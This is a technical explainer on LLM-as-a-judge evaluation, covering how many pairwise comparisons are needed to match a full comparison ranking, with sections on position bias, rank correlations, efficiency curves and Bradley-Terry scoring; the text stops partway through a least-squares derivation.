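# How many pairwise judgements an LLM judge needs to match a full comparison

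## Pairwise judging, rank correlation and the cost of comparing every pair

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually the output of another language model. Researchers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because tasks like summarising an article or writing a story have no single right answer to check against. In pairwise judging, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one. With enough of these judgements, a researcher can rank all the outputs from best to worst.

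Ten outputs make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and every pair needs at least one query to the judge. Researchers therefore look for ways to judge only some of the pairs and still get nearly the same ranking, and they report how few were enough. Interpreting that number requires knowing what one judgement consists of and what it means for two rankings to agree. In this report, a candidate is any item in the ranking, a comparison is one judgement between two candidates on one input, and a call is one query to the judge.

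### What the judge returns

The prompt for a comparison is short. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) gave the judge an article and two summaries, labelled "Summary A" and "Summary B", and asked which summary was more coherent. The simplest way to use the answer is to take the letter as the judge's verdict. Some prompts allow more than two verdicts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used five, from a clear loss through a tie to a clear win.

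A language model produces more than the letter, though. Before it writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a weight, or logit, for every token that could come next. Fathullah and Gales begin the judge's answer with the word "Summary", so that the next token is almost certain to be A or B, and then keep only the weights for those two letters. If a is the weight for "A" and b the weight for "B", the judge probability that the first text is better is

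p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With a = 2 and b = 1, p is about 0.73. A wins if p exceeds 0.5, but this rule discards much of the information in p, since 0.51 and 0.99 both count as a win for A. Some commercial models return only text and no weights. For these, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, suggest asking the same question several times and using the share of answers that pick A, which multiplies the number of calls.

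The extra information seems to be useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared averaging over a judge's probabilities with taking its single most likely answer. They tested four judge models on both single scores and pairs, and averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They also found that having the judge write out its reasoning before answering can remove most of this information. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked pairs on one dataset, its answers had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasoning first and 0.002 with it. Once the reasoning is written, it almost completely determines the answer, so the judge probability adds little to the verdict.

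One can also ask the judge to state a probability. Landesberg (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The average gap between the stated probability and how often the judge was right was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities from the token weights.

### Position bias

LLM judges often favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. This position bias can favour either the first or the second candidate. In 2023 Liusie and colleagues had judges from the FlanT5 and Llama 2 families compare summaries in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose the first summary half of the time. The judges chose it between 13% and 68% of the time, depending on the model, the criterion and the prompt. Llama2-chat-7B, which has seven billion parameters, chose the first summary in 41% of coherence comparisons with one prompt and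 68% with another that differed by only a few words.

Judges of the same size can also differ a lot in how much they favour the first text. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* that Llama2-7B gave the first text an average probability of 0.78, while Mistral-7B gave it 0.51. Llama2-7B still agreed more with human ratings once the researchers had corrected for its bias.

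The usual fix is a debiased comparison: the judge answers once in each order, and the researcher averages the two probabilities. Write p(i,j) for the probability that i is better when i comes first, and p(j,i) for the probability that j is better when j comes first. Then

debiased p(i,j) = ½ × [p(i,j) + (1 − p(j,i))]

For example, suppose summary i scores 0.8 when it comes first, and summary j scores 0.7 when it does. The two verdicts contradict each other, because the summary shown first wins both times. Summary i scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when it comes second, so its average is ½ × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.55, which puts it slightly ahead.

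Averaging a judge's probabilities over both response orders before choosing a winner can be more accurate than choosing a winner in each order and combining the verdicts. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, a dataset of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. Accuracy was 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first and 56.7% when they combined the verdicts. If the two orders give contradictory verdicts, combining them produces a tie, but the averaged probabilities usually still favor one response.

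Judging a pair in both orders to cancel position bias takes two calls. The alternative is to judge it in one order and remove the judge's average bias afterwards, for instance by moving the threshold for a win from 0.5 to whatever value makes each position win half the time. In 2024 Liusie and colleagues compared a one-order correction of this kind with judging both orders on a large set of stories, and the two performed about equally well. One order often did better when few calls were available, plausibly because the same number of calls then covers more pairs.

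### Two settings and their counts

Researchers use pairwise judging for two different jobs, and the counts differ.

In the first job, the candidates are texts for the same input, such as 16 summaries of one article. N candidates form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes N(N−1) calls. Sixteen summaries therefore need 120 comparisons, or 240 calls. Doubling the candidates to 32 slightly more than quadruples the comparisons, to 496. Many papers count the two orders as separate comparisons, which gives 240 for 16 summaries, so it helps to check which count a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

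In the second job the candidates are models. Every model answers every prompt in a set, and the judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. With M models the number of comparisons is

M(M−1)/2 × number of prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. The 22 models form 231 pairs, which gives 231 × 750 = 173,250 comparisons. They did this with each of five judges, for a total of 866,250. Judging each pair of responses in both orders would double these figures. Popular leaderboards avoid most of these comparisons by comparing every model with a single reference model, the anchor.

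When ranking summaries, the judge compares each pair once (or once in each order), so a single mistake directly affects the data. Each pair of models gets 750 comparisons, so random mistakes largely average out, although a systematic bias remains. To reduce the number of comparisons, one can drop either prompts or pairs when ranking models, but only pairs when ranking 16 summaries of one article.

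### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0. The rank quality of an evaluation is the rank correlation between its ranking and a reference ranking, often one from human scores. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both common. The two papers by Liusie and colleagues and the one by Fathullah and Gales use Spearman's, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues use Kendall's.

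For Spearman's coefficient, take the difference d between each candidate's two ranks, square the differences and add them up:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient works on pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same candidate ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Here is an example with five candidates, where the judge swaps the top two and the bottom two:

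| Candidate | Human rank | Judge rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five candidates make ten pairs. Two of them, P with Q and S with T, are discordant and the other eight are concordant, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

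The same two rankings therefore have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and a Kendall correlation of 0.6, so a Spearman figure from one paper can't be compared directly with a Kendall figure from another. Kendall's is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2, which is 80% here.

The coefficients can also differ on which of two judges is better. A second judge might rank the candidates Q, R, P, S, T. It also gets two pairs wrong, P with Q and P with R, so τ is again 0.6. But P has dropped two places, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ falls to 0.7. Because Spearman's coefficient squares the differences, one candidate far out of place lowers it more than several that are each off by one, while Kendall's counts only the pairs in the wrong order.

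Ties occur when two summaries have the same average human score, or when two candidates win the same number of comparisons. For Spearman's coefficient, tied candidates share the average of the places they occupy. If the human raters had tied P and Q at the top in the table above, both would get rank 1.5. The Σd² formula is then no longer exact, and one has to compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. This gives 0.872, while the Σd² formula would give 0.875. The error is small here and grows with the number of ties.

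For Kendall's coefficient, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. If one only leaves such pairs out of C and D, even two identical rankings with a tie in them cannot reach 1. The version known as tau-b corrects for this by shrinking the denominator:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((n − t)(n − u))

Here n is the total number of pairs, t the number tied in the first ranking and u the number tied in the second. In the example with P and Q tied, C = 8, D = 1, n = 10, t = 1 and u = 0, so τ-b = 7/√90, or about 0.74. Without the correction it would be 0.70.

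### SummEval and HANNA

This work often uses two datasets with human scores. One of them, SummEval, has 100 articles, each with 16 machine-generated summaries. Human raters scored every summary for coherence (whether its sentences fit together), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency and relevance (whether it picks out what is important). For one criterion, comparing every pair of summaries in both orders takes 240 calls per article, or 24,000 calls for the whole dataset. Judging all four criteria takes 96,000.

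Researchers usually compute Spearman's coefficient separately for the 16 summaries of each article and then average over the 100 articles. Pooling all 1,600 summaries into one list could inflate the correlation. Landesberg shows this effect in a different dataset, where GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts. The ordinary correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over the whole pool, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Much of the pooled agreement arose because some prompts were easy or hard for every candidate, which doesn't help rank the answers to a single prompt.

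HANNA is a set of 1,056 machine-generated stories that people rated on six criteria. Researchers rank all the stories in a single list, so a full comparison covers 557,040 pairs, or 1,114,080 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. At one call per second, that would take almost thirteen days. In 2024, Liusie and colleagues sampled 200,000 comparisons instead of running them all. They ranked the stories separately for coherence, complexity and surprise, whereas Fathullah and Gales averaged the six human ratings into one overall score, so the two papers compare their HANNA rankings with different human scores.

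### Why compare pairs at all

A judge can also score each output alone, say from 1 to 10. Scoring 16 summaries this way takes 16 calls, compared with 240 for the full comparison. Scoring 22 models on 750 prompts takes 16,500 calls, compared with at least 173,250.

The early argument for pairwise comparison, which takes more model calls than scoring, was that small open models were very bad at giving scores. In 2023, Liusie and colleagues had FlanT5-3B score SummEval summaries for coherence, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.145 with the human ratings. When the same model compared summaries in pairs, the correlation was 0.512.

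Much stronger judges can still gain from comparing answers directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 choose the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs, first by scoring the answers separately from 0 to 100 and then by comparing them directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs because GPT-5 used only about twenty different values, while direct comparisons tied in 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves, from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, but Landesberg used the same pairs for both methods.

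The same paper also has a result against pairwise judging. When GPT-5 had to find the best of four answers, comparing all six pairs gave a recovery of 68.6%, while scoring each answer separately gave 79.8% for about half the tokens. This test had only 40 prompts, and they seem unusual, because GPT-5's separate scores had a recovery of 21.0% in the best-of-four task on the main set of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 also made only six calls for the six pairs, so no pair was judged in both orders, and position bias may explain part of the loss. However, GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, showed the same pattern on 100 prompts, with 12.3% for pairs and 26.2% for scores.

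The judge's strength probably matters too. In Wang and colleagues' RewardBench tests, GPT-4o was more accurate when it ranked pairs (90.5%) than when it gave separate scores (88.0%), while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate scores (79.3%) than with ranking pairs (74.2%).

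## Defining the number of comparisons needed to match the full set

Researchers choose a level of ranking quality and look for the smallest number of comparisons, or budget, that reaches it.

Write Q(K) for the average rank quality with K comparisons and Q(full) for its value in the full comparison. The researcher picks a target fraction q, such as 0.9. The comparisons to target are then

K*(q) = the smallest K for which Q(K) ≥ q × Q(full)

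Fathullah and Gales use this measure with q = 0.9. In one of their tests, FlanT5-3B ranked SummEval summaries for coherence. Its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.492 when it made all 240 comparisons per article, counting the two orders of each pair separately. The target was therefore 0.9 × 0.492 = 0.443. The judge needed about 83 comparisons to reach this target with an older rule for choosing pairs, and about 28 with the rule that Fathullah and Gales recommend.

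Both rules had to reach the same correlation with human scores, 0.443. A shared target is fair because a method that ranks badly even with all the pairs would otherwise get an easier one. The target is low, so a ranking that "matches" the full comparison here has moderate agreement with human scores at best.

### Replaying stored judgements

Finding K* doesn't require a new run of the judge for every budget. Liusie and colleagues instead simulated the smaller budgets in their 2024 paper. Together with the reading of the target at the end, the procedure is:

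1. Ask the judge about every pair of summaries for an article, in both orders, and store the answers.
2. Pick a budget K, draw K of the stored answers at random and ignore the rest.
3. Turn those K answers into scores, rank the summaries, and compute the correlation with the human scores.
4. Do the same for all 100 articles and average the correlations.
5. Repeat the random draw 100 times and record the mean and the standard deviation.
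6. Increase K and go back to step 2, until K covers the full set.
7. Plot the means against K, draw a horizontal line at q × Q(full), and read off where the curve first reaches it.

The plot in step 7 is the efficiency curve. Liusie and colleagues start it at two comparisons per text, which is 32 for 16 summaries. They make sure every text appears in at least one comparison, because a text that is never compared would have no score.

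With a small change to step 2, the procedure also works for a selection rule, the method that decides which pair the judge sees next. The rule picks a pair, the program looks up the stored answer, and the rule can use that answer to pick the next one. In either case, the researcher has to collect judgements for the full set to learn how many were unnecessary.

On the HANNA stories, Liusie and colleagues used their sample of 200,000 comparisons as the pool and drew 20 random subsets, instead of 100, for each number of comparisons. Q(full) is therefore an estimate, but probably a good one, since the performance of their better scoring methods had mostly levelled off by ten comparisons per story, or about 10,500 in total.

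Replaying stored answers hides one source of error, because a judge that writes out a verdict may give a different one the next time, while a replay always uses the first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models judged the same pairs 50 times each over 29 tasks. Verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and the rate was above 20% for 28% of the questions. The problem is much smaller when the researcher calculates the judge's preference from its token probabilities, because these hardly change between runs.

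The error bars on an efficiency curve are misleading at the right-hand end. When K = 240 out of 240, all 100 draws contain the same answers, so their standard deviation is zero, even if the judge flipped a coin for every pair.

Step 7 also leaves open whether to average the runs and find where the mean curve crosses the target, or to find the crossing in each run and average the crossings. The second method tends to give smaller budgets because a single run is jagged, and a lucky jump counts as the first crossing even if the next few comparisons undo it. Fathullah and Gales report their two budgets as 82.8 ± 9.8 and 28.1 ± 3.4 comparisons. The decimals mean that they either averaged several crossings or interpolated between budgets, but they don't explain what the ± covers.

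Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms use the same kind of measure. *COCO*, a benchmarking platform for such algorithms (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), counts the evaluations until quality first passes the target. Without noise this is safe, because it tracks the best solution so far, which can't get worse. But a rank correlation can fall as comparisons are added. In many of Fathullah and Gales's tests, quality peaked before the full set and then fell, which they think is related to overconfidence. Such a curve can cross the target, dip below it and cross again. A stricter definition would take the smallest K after which the curve stays above the target.

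### Human scores or the judge's own full ranking

Besides human scores, the other common source for the reference ranking is the judge's own results in the full comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this ranking "gold", although they also obtain a human one. *UniCBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for deciding which models to compare on which prompts, also takes the scores from all possible comparisons as the ground truth.

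Some papers count misplaced pairs instead of computing a correlation. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, ranks 150 candidates for each query using 1,500 comparisons instead of all 11,175. About 700 pairs end up in a different order than in the exhaustive ranking. If there are no ties, that is a Kendall correlation of 1 − 2 × 700/11,175, or about 0.87.

When the reference is the judge's own full ranking, the full comparison scores exactly 1, however bad the judge is. A judge that always picked the longer text would get a perfect score, and a small number of comparisons would be enough to reproduce its ranking. This reference requires no human scores, but it only measures how well a subset of comparisons reproduces the full set's ranking, and readers usually want to know how well the judge agrees with people.

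One can get from one to the other, but only roughly. Let r be the correlation between the partial ranking and the full one, and h the correlation between the full ranking and the human one. The correlation between the partial ranking and the human one then has to lie in the range

rh ± √((1 − r²)(1 − h²))

A LessWrong post, *when is correlation transitive*, has a short proof. It is about ordinary correlations, but Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ranks, so the proof carries over. Rescale each column of ranks to have mean 0 and variance 1. Call the columns P (partial), F (full) and H (human). Each of P and H splits into a part that follows F and a leftover part that has no correlation with F:

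P = rF + √(1 − r²) A

H = hF + √(1 − h²) B

Multiplying the two and averaging over the candidates gives

correlation of P and H = rh + √((1 − r²)(1 − h²)) × (correlation of A and B)

The last factor can be anything from −1 to 1, and these two extremes give the ends of the range. The result also holds for correlations averaged over 100 articles, because the same argument applies to a single long column containing the rescaled ranks of all the articles.

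If the partial ranking's correlation with the judge's full ranking is r = 0.9, and the full ranking's correlation with human scores is h = 0.5, then rh = 0.45 and the square root is √(0.19 × 0.75) = 0.38. The partial ranking's correlation with human scores could therefore be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Even r = 0.99 only narrows this range to between 0.37 and 0.62. So a paper that reports a correlation of 0.9 with the judge's full ranking has not shown that the partial ranking keeps 90% of the agreement with humans.

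In practice, the correlation between the partial ranking and the human scores is often close to rh, its value when A and B are uncorrelated. A is how the partial ranking differs from the full one, and B is how the human scores differ from the full ranking. If the researcher draws the pairs at random, A depends mostly on which pairs are missing, which has nothing to do with the human scores. The LessWrong post also shows that rh is the average value of this correlation for three variables that are random apart from the two known correlations.

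Here r is the partial ranking's correlation with the full ranking, and h is the full ranking's correlation with human judgements. When the partial ranking's correlation with human judgements is rh, its share of the full ranking's human correlation is rh/h = r. Reaching 90% of the full ranking's human correlation therefore takes the same number of comparisons as reaching a correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking.

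A selection rule makes this less certain, since it may leave out comparisons that would have misled the ranking, or ones that would have helped. With r = 0.9 and h = 0.5, a correlation of only 0.13 between A and B raises the partial ranking's agreement with the human ranking from 0.45 to 0.50, the same as the full comparison's. This could explain the curves that peak early. If the last comparisons move the ranking away from the human one, a partial ranking can beat the full ranking while still differing from it.

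### Other ways to report a saving

Comparisons to target is read from the efficiency curve along a horizontal line, at the target correlation. An alternative is to draw a vertical line, which fixes the number of comparisons, and report the correlation there. Liusie and colleagues do this with 48 of the 240 comparisons. When they used FlanT5-3B's probabilities in a version of the Bradley-Terry model, its average Spearman correlation over the four SummEval criteria was 0.426, against 0.443 with the full set. Llama2-7B's was 0.268, against 0.284. Both judges pass a 90% target with 48 comparisons, since they reach 96% and 94% of their full-set correlations, but reporting the correlations themselves also shows that Llama2-7B's ranking is much worse.

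Hansen and colleagues nevertheless prefer the horizontal line, because "twice as fast" means something on its own, while a difference in quality doesn't show how hard it was to achieve. A gain from 0.40 to 0.44 might take ten more comparisons or a hundred. However, *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a review of practice in the field, points out that a fixed budget always produces a result. Some runs never reach a fixed target, and the researcher must decide how to handle them. Dropping them from the average would make an unreliable method look fast.

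With an LLM judge, adding comparisons may never reach the target. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measures top-k recall, the share of the best k candidates that the method finds, as the number of comparisons grows. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and no correction for its bias, recall levelled off while the top k was still wrong. A target above that level has no K*.

A third measure is the percentage saved at equal quality, which depends on the baseline. Yuan and colleagues report that UniCBE saves over 17% of the budget at a Pearson correlation above 0.995 with the ground truth. That saving is relative to choosing comparisons at random, which already takes far fewer judgements than a full comparison. Fathullah and Gales's 28.1 comparisons are a saving of 88% relative to the full 240, but 66% relative to the 82.8 that the older rule needed.

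When the only question is which of two models is better, Han and Kim (2026) use a stability rule in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They draw 1,000 random samples of n judged prompts, with replacement, and check how often a sample favours the same model as the full set of human votes. The required sample size is the smallest n they tested (25, 50 or 100) at which at least 95% of the samples favour that model.

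Under this rule, if there are no ties and the judge prefers the better model on 60% of prompts, roughly 65 prompts are enough for the sample's majority to be right 95% of the time. If the judge prefers it on only 55% of prompts, this takes about 270, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the sample. If the judge prefers the wrong model overall, no sample size is enough. The rule is easier to interpret than a share of a correlation, but it gives one number for each pair of models and none for the ranking as a whole.

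### Why the crossing point moves so easily

Here is an invented efficiency curve for 16 summaries, with a Spearman correlation of 0.500 in the full comparison:

| Comparisons | Spearman correlation | Share of the full value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.390 | 78% |
| 40 | 0.450 | 90% |
| 60 | 0.470 | 94% |
| 80 | 0.480 | 96% |
| 120 | 0.490 | 98% |
| 160 | 0.495 | 99% |
| 240 | 0.500 | 100% |

The curve gives the share of quality lost with K comparisons as 4.8/K − 0.02. Keeping 90% of the full set's quality takes 40 comparisons, keeping 95% takes 69, and keeping 99% takes 160. The same data could therefore be used to report an 83%, 71% or 33% reduction in comparisons, depending on the target.

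The 90% threshold is a convention, and nothing in the data is a reason to prefer it to the other two. Whether a loss of 10% is acceptable depends on what the ranking is for. For example, finding a clearly bad summary needs less precision than choosing between the best two.

The difficulty of a target also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0 but agree on the order of about 50% of pairs, so a fraction of the correlation is a fraction of the improvement over chance, while a fraction of the share of pairs in the right order also counts pairs ordered correctly by chance. Suppose the full comparison has a Kendall correlation (τ) of 0.4 with the human ranking, which without ties means that 70% of pairs are in the right order. Keeping 90% of the correlation means τ = 0.36, or 68% of pairs. Keeping 90% of the share means 63% of pairs,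 or τ = 0.26, which is only 65% of the original correlation. The second target is much easier to reach, though both could be called "90% of full performance".

Errors in the measured curve also shift the crossing more where the curve is flatter. In the example, if the curve is off by 0.005 in either direction, the 90% crossing falls between 37 and 44 comparisons, which is a harmless range. The 95% crossing falls between 60 and 80. The 99% crossing falls between 120 and 240, so the same error determines whether the method saves half of the comparisons or none. The crossing is more reliable where the curve is steeper, which is a decent practical argument for using 90% rather than 99%.

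An error of 0.005 is small compared with the sampling error of a Spearman correlation on few candidates. If two rankings of N candidates are unrelated, the variance of the coefficient is exactly 1/(N − 1), a result that *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) also derives. The standard error is therefore 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.26 for 16 summaries and 0.03 for the 1,056 HANNA stories. It shrinks as the true correlation grows and is zero for a perfect one. For a judge with a correlation of around 0.5, it is still large enough to make the crossing point on a single article nearly meaningless.

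Kendall's coefficient doesn't solve this. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) gives its variance for unrelated rankings as 2(2N + 5)/(9N(N − 1)), so the standard error for 16 candidates is 0.19. This is lower than 0.26, but Kendall correlations are usually smaller as well.

Averaging over 100 articles helps more, reducing the 0.26 to 0.026, and probably to nearer 0.02 for a judge with a correlation of 0.5. Part of this error cancels in K* because Q(K) and Q(full) come from the same articles, so an unusually easy set raises both. But almost all of it would have to cancel to bring the error below 0.005. A different set of 100 articles could easily give a different budget at a 95% or 99% target.

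When the candidates are models, there is only one ranking, so the correlation can't be averaged over articles. More prompts make each model's score more precise, but there are still only a couple of dozen models to rank. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) measured how much the correlation varies in this setting. It used judges from the Qwen2.5 family to rank 26 models from random sets of 6,500 judgements, and compared the rankings with human ones. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.189, close to the 0.20 that the formula gives for unrelated rankings of 26 candidates.

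The largest judge, with 72 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.074. A target of 90% of that average would be 0.088 lower, which is barely more than the typical change from drawing a new sample of prompts. For the same number of judgements, the judge's rate of agreement with individual human votes varied by only 0.006. Salinas and colleagues therefore used the agreement rate rather than the rank correlation to choose between judges.

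## Turning a partial set of comparisons into scores

The replay procedure turns K judgements into scores before ranking, and there are several methods for doing this. They give almost the same ranking once the judge has compared every pair, but with a fifth of the comparisons, the choice of method can matter more than the choice of judge.

### Share of wins and average probability

The simplest score is the share of its comparisons that a candidate wins:

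share of wins of i = wins of i / comparisons involving i

Averaging the judge's probabilities instead keeps the information that a bare win or loss discards. If candidate i has met n opponents, its score is

average probability of i = (1/n) × Σ p(i,j)

where the sum runs over those opponents and p(i,j) is the debiased probability that i is better.

Neither score accounts for which opponents an item was compared with. In an invented example with four summaries, the judge compares four of the six possible pairs. The judge returns only text, so the researcher asks about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and counts each answer as a win for the summary it favours.

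| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| W and X | 15 | 5 |
| W and Z | 18 | 2 |
| X and Z | 15 | 5 |
| Y and Z | 12 | 8 |

W wins 33 of 40 (83%), Y wins 12 of 20 (60%), X wins 20 of 40 (50%) and Z wins 15 of 60 (25%). Ranking by share of wins puts Y ahead of X, even though X did better against Z, the only opponent they share. X has a lower share because half of its comparisons were against W, the strongest summary, which was never compared with Y. Averaging probabilities produces the same error. If the judge had returned probabilities of 0.75, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 for the four pairs, Y would average 0.60 and X 0.50.

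### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for opponents. It gives each candidate a score s and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If π = e^s is a candidate's strength, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

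so a candidate with three times the strength of another wins three times out of four.

The researcher wants the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. These scores maximise the likelihood, which is the product of P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons. No general formula gives the answer, but Ernst Zermelo published a method in 1929 that reaches it by repeating one update for each candidate:

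new π_i = wins of i / Σ [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

Here n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the sum runs over i's opponents. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the update and cut the average number of rounds from about 1,270 to 12 on simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games. Either version takes very little compute compared with querying an LLM.

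In the example, strengths of 9 for W, 3 for X, 1.5 for Y and 1 for Z fit the data exactly. For instance, W should beat X in 9/(9 + 3) = 75% of answers, or 15 of 20. The ranking is now W, X, Y, Z, with X ahead of Y. The model also predicts that X would beat Y 67% of the time, although the judge never compared them.

At the best-fitting scores, every candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number, as Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. For X, the expected number is 20 × 3/12 + 20 × 3/4 = 20, which matches the table.

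This property also explains why the correction doesn't change the ranking in a full comparison, where i's expected number of wins is the sum of P(i beats j) over all the other candidates. Adding half a win for each candidate against itself gives every candidate the same list of opponents, so the sum is larger for whichever candidate has the higher score. More wins therefore always mean a higher score, and the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by share of wins.

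Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a common alternative. They update two players' scores after each game, so the final scores depend on the order of the games. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elo ranked language models inconsistently.

### Why the comparisons must link all candidates

If the judge compares only W with X and Y with Z, the data contain no information about whether W is better than Y. Adding the same number to the scores of Y and Z doesn't change the fit. To put all candidates on one scale, the comparisons have to link them, directly or through other candidates. This takes at least N − 1 comparisons (15 for 16 summaries), because N candidates start as N separate groups and each comparison joins at most two groups into one.

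A chain of 15 comparisons links the summaries but ranks them badly. Suppose each comparison measures a score difference with an independent error of variance v. The estimated difference between the summaries at the two ends of the chain includes all 15 errors, so its variance is 15v. If the judge compares all 120 pairs, the best estimate of the same difference has variance v/8. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the error more generally to how efficiently information spreads through the network of comparisons.

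When the judge gives only wins and losses, linking all the candidates through comparisons is not enough to guarantee finite scores. Butler and Whelan describe Ford's 1957 proof that finite scores exist only if the candidates cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. The condition fails when one summary wins all its comparisons. Raising that summary's score always makes the data more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite.

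This happens easily when there are few comparisons. Suppose the judge in the example had given just one verdict per pair, for the summary that won more of the 20 answers. Z would have lost all three of its comparisons, and no finite solution would exist.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any data. Newman uses one that works like adding two invented games for each candidate, a win and a loss against an average player. This keeps all scores finite and links every candidate to every other through the average player. With the four single verdicts, the strengths are about 2.3 for W, 1.4 for Y, 0.9 for X and 0.3 for Z. Y is ahead of X again, so the prior makes a solution possible but doesn't replace the missing information about X's harder opponents.

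If the comparisons leave two groups unlinked, this prior pulls both towards the same average. The ranking across groups then depends on the assumption that they are about equally good. Liusie and colleagues use a different prior in their 2024 experiments, adding 1/(N − 1) of a win to each comparison they selected. This keeps the scores of unbeaten summaries finite, but it can't link separate groups, because it adds nothing between summaries that weren't compared.

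### Using the judge's probabilities

To use judge probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, Liusie and colleagues replace each verdict with a split one. A comparison in which the judge gives i a probability p contributes

P(i beats j)^p × P(j beats i)^(1 − p)

to the likelihood. A probability of 0.75 thus counts as three-quarters of a win for i and a quarter of a win for j. In the example, single probabilities of 0.75, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 give exactly the same strengths as the 80 answers did.

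Every comparison now gives both candidates part of a win, unless the probability is exactly 0 or 1. Scores are therefore finite once the comparisons link all candidates, even if there are only N − 1 comparisons. When the judge has compared every pair, this version ranks the candidates in the same order as average probability does, by the same argument as for full comparisons above.

If the judge sees each pair in only one order, a constant b can absorb the position bias:

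P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j + b))

Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage. Liusie and colleagues calculate b from the average probability the judge assigns to the first text. For Llama2-7B this average was 0.78, so b = ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27. Fathullah and Gales instead estimate b together with the scores.

### The Gaussian version

Liusie and colleagues also propose a version that needs no repeated updates. It assumes that the difference between two scores follows a normal distribution, with a mean that rises in a straight line with the judge probability and the same variance for every comparison. When they checked these assumptions against human scores, both looked reasonable for several judges. The most probable scores are then the ones that minimise

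Σ (s_i − s_j − (p(i,j) − ½))²

This is ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution:

s = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ m

The matrix W has one row per comparison, with 1 in the column for i, −1 in the column for j and 0 elsewhere. The vector m lists the values of p(i,j) − ½. One extra row sets the first candidate's score to zero, because adding the same number to all scores would otherwise leave the fit unchanged. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) uses the same kind of least-squares fit for incomplete data such as film ratings.

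At the minimum, each candidate's score satisfies

s_i = average over i's opponents of (s_j + p(i,j) − ½)

A candidate's score is therefore its average margin plus the average score of its opponents. Average probability leaves out the opponents' scores. In the example, the scores are 0.43 for W, 0.22 for X, 0.10 for Y and 0 for Z, so X is again ahead of Y. The fit is not perfect this time. The judge's margins of 0.25 for W over X and 0.25 for X over Z imply a margin of 0.50 for W over Z, but its probability of 0.90 gives a margin of only 0.40. Least squares spreads this discrepancy over the three comparisons.

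When the judge has compared every pair, i's opponents are all the other candidates. If the scores add up to zero, the opponents' scores add up to −s_i, and the equation becomes

(N − 1) s_i = −s_i + Σ (p(i,j) − ½)

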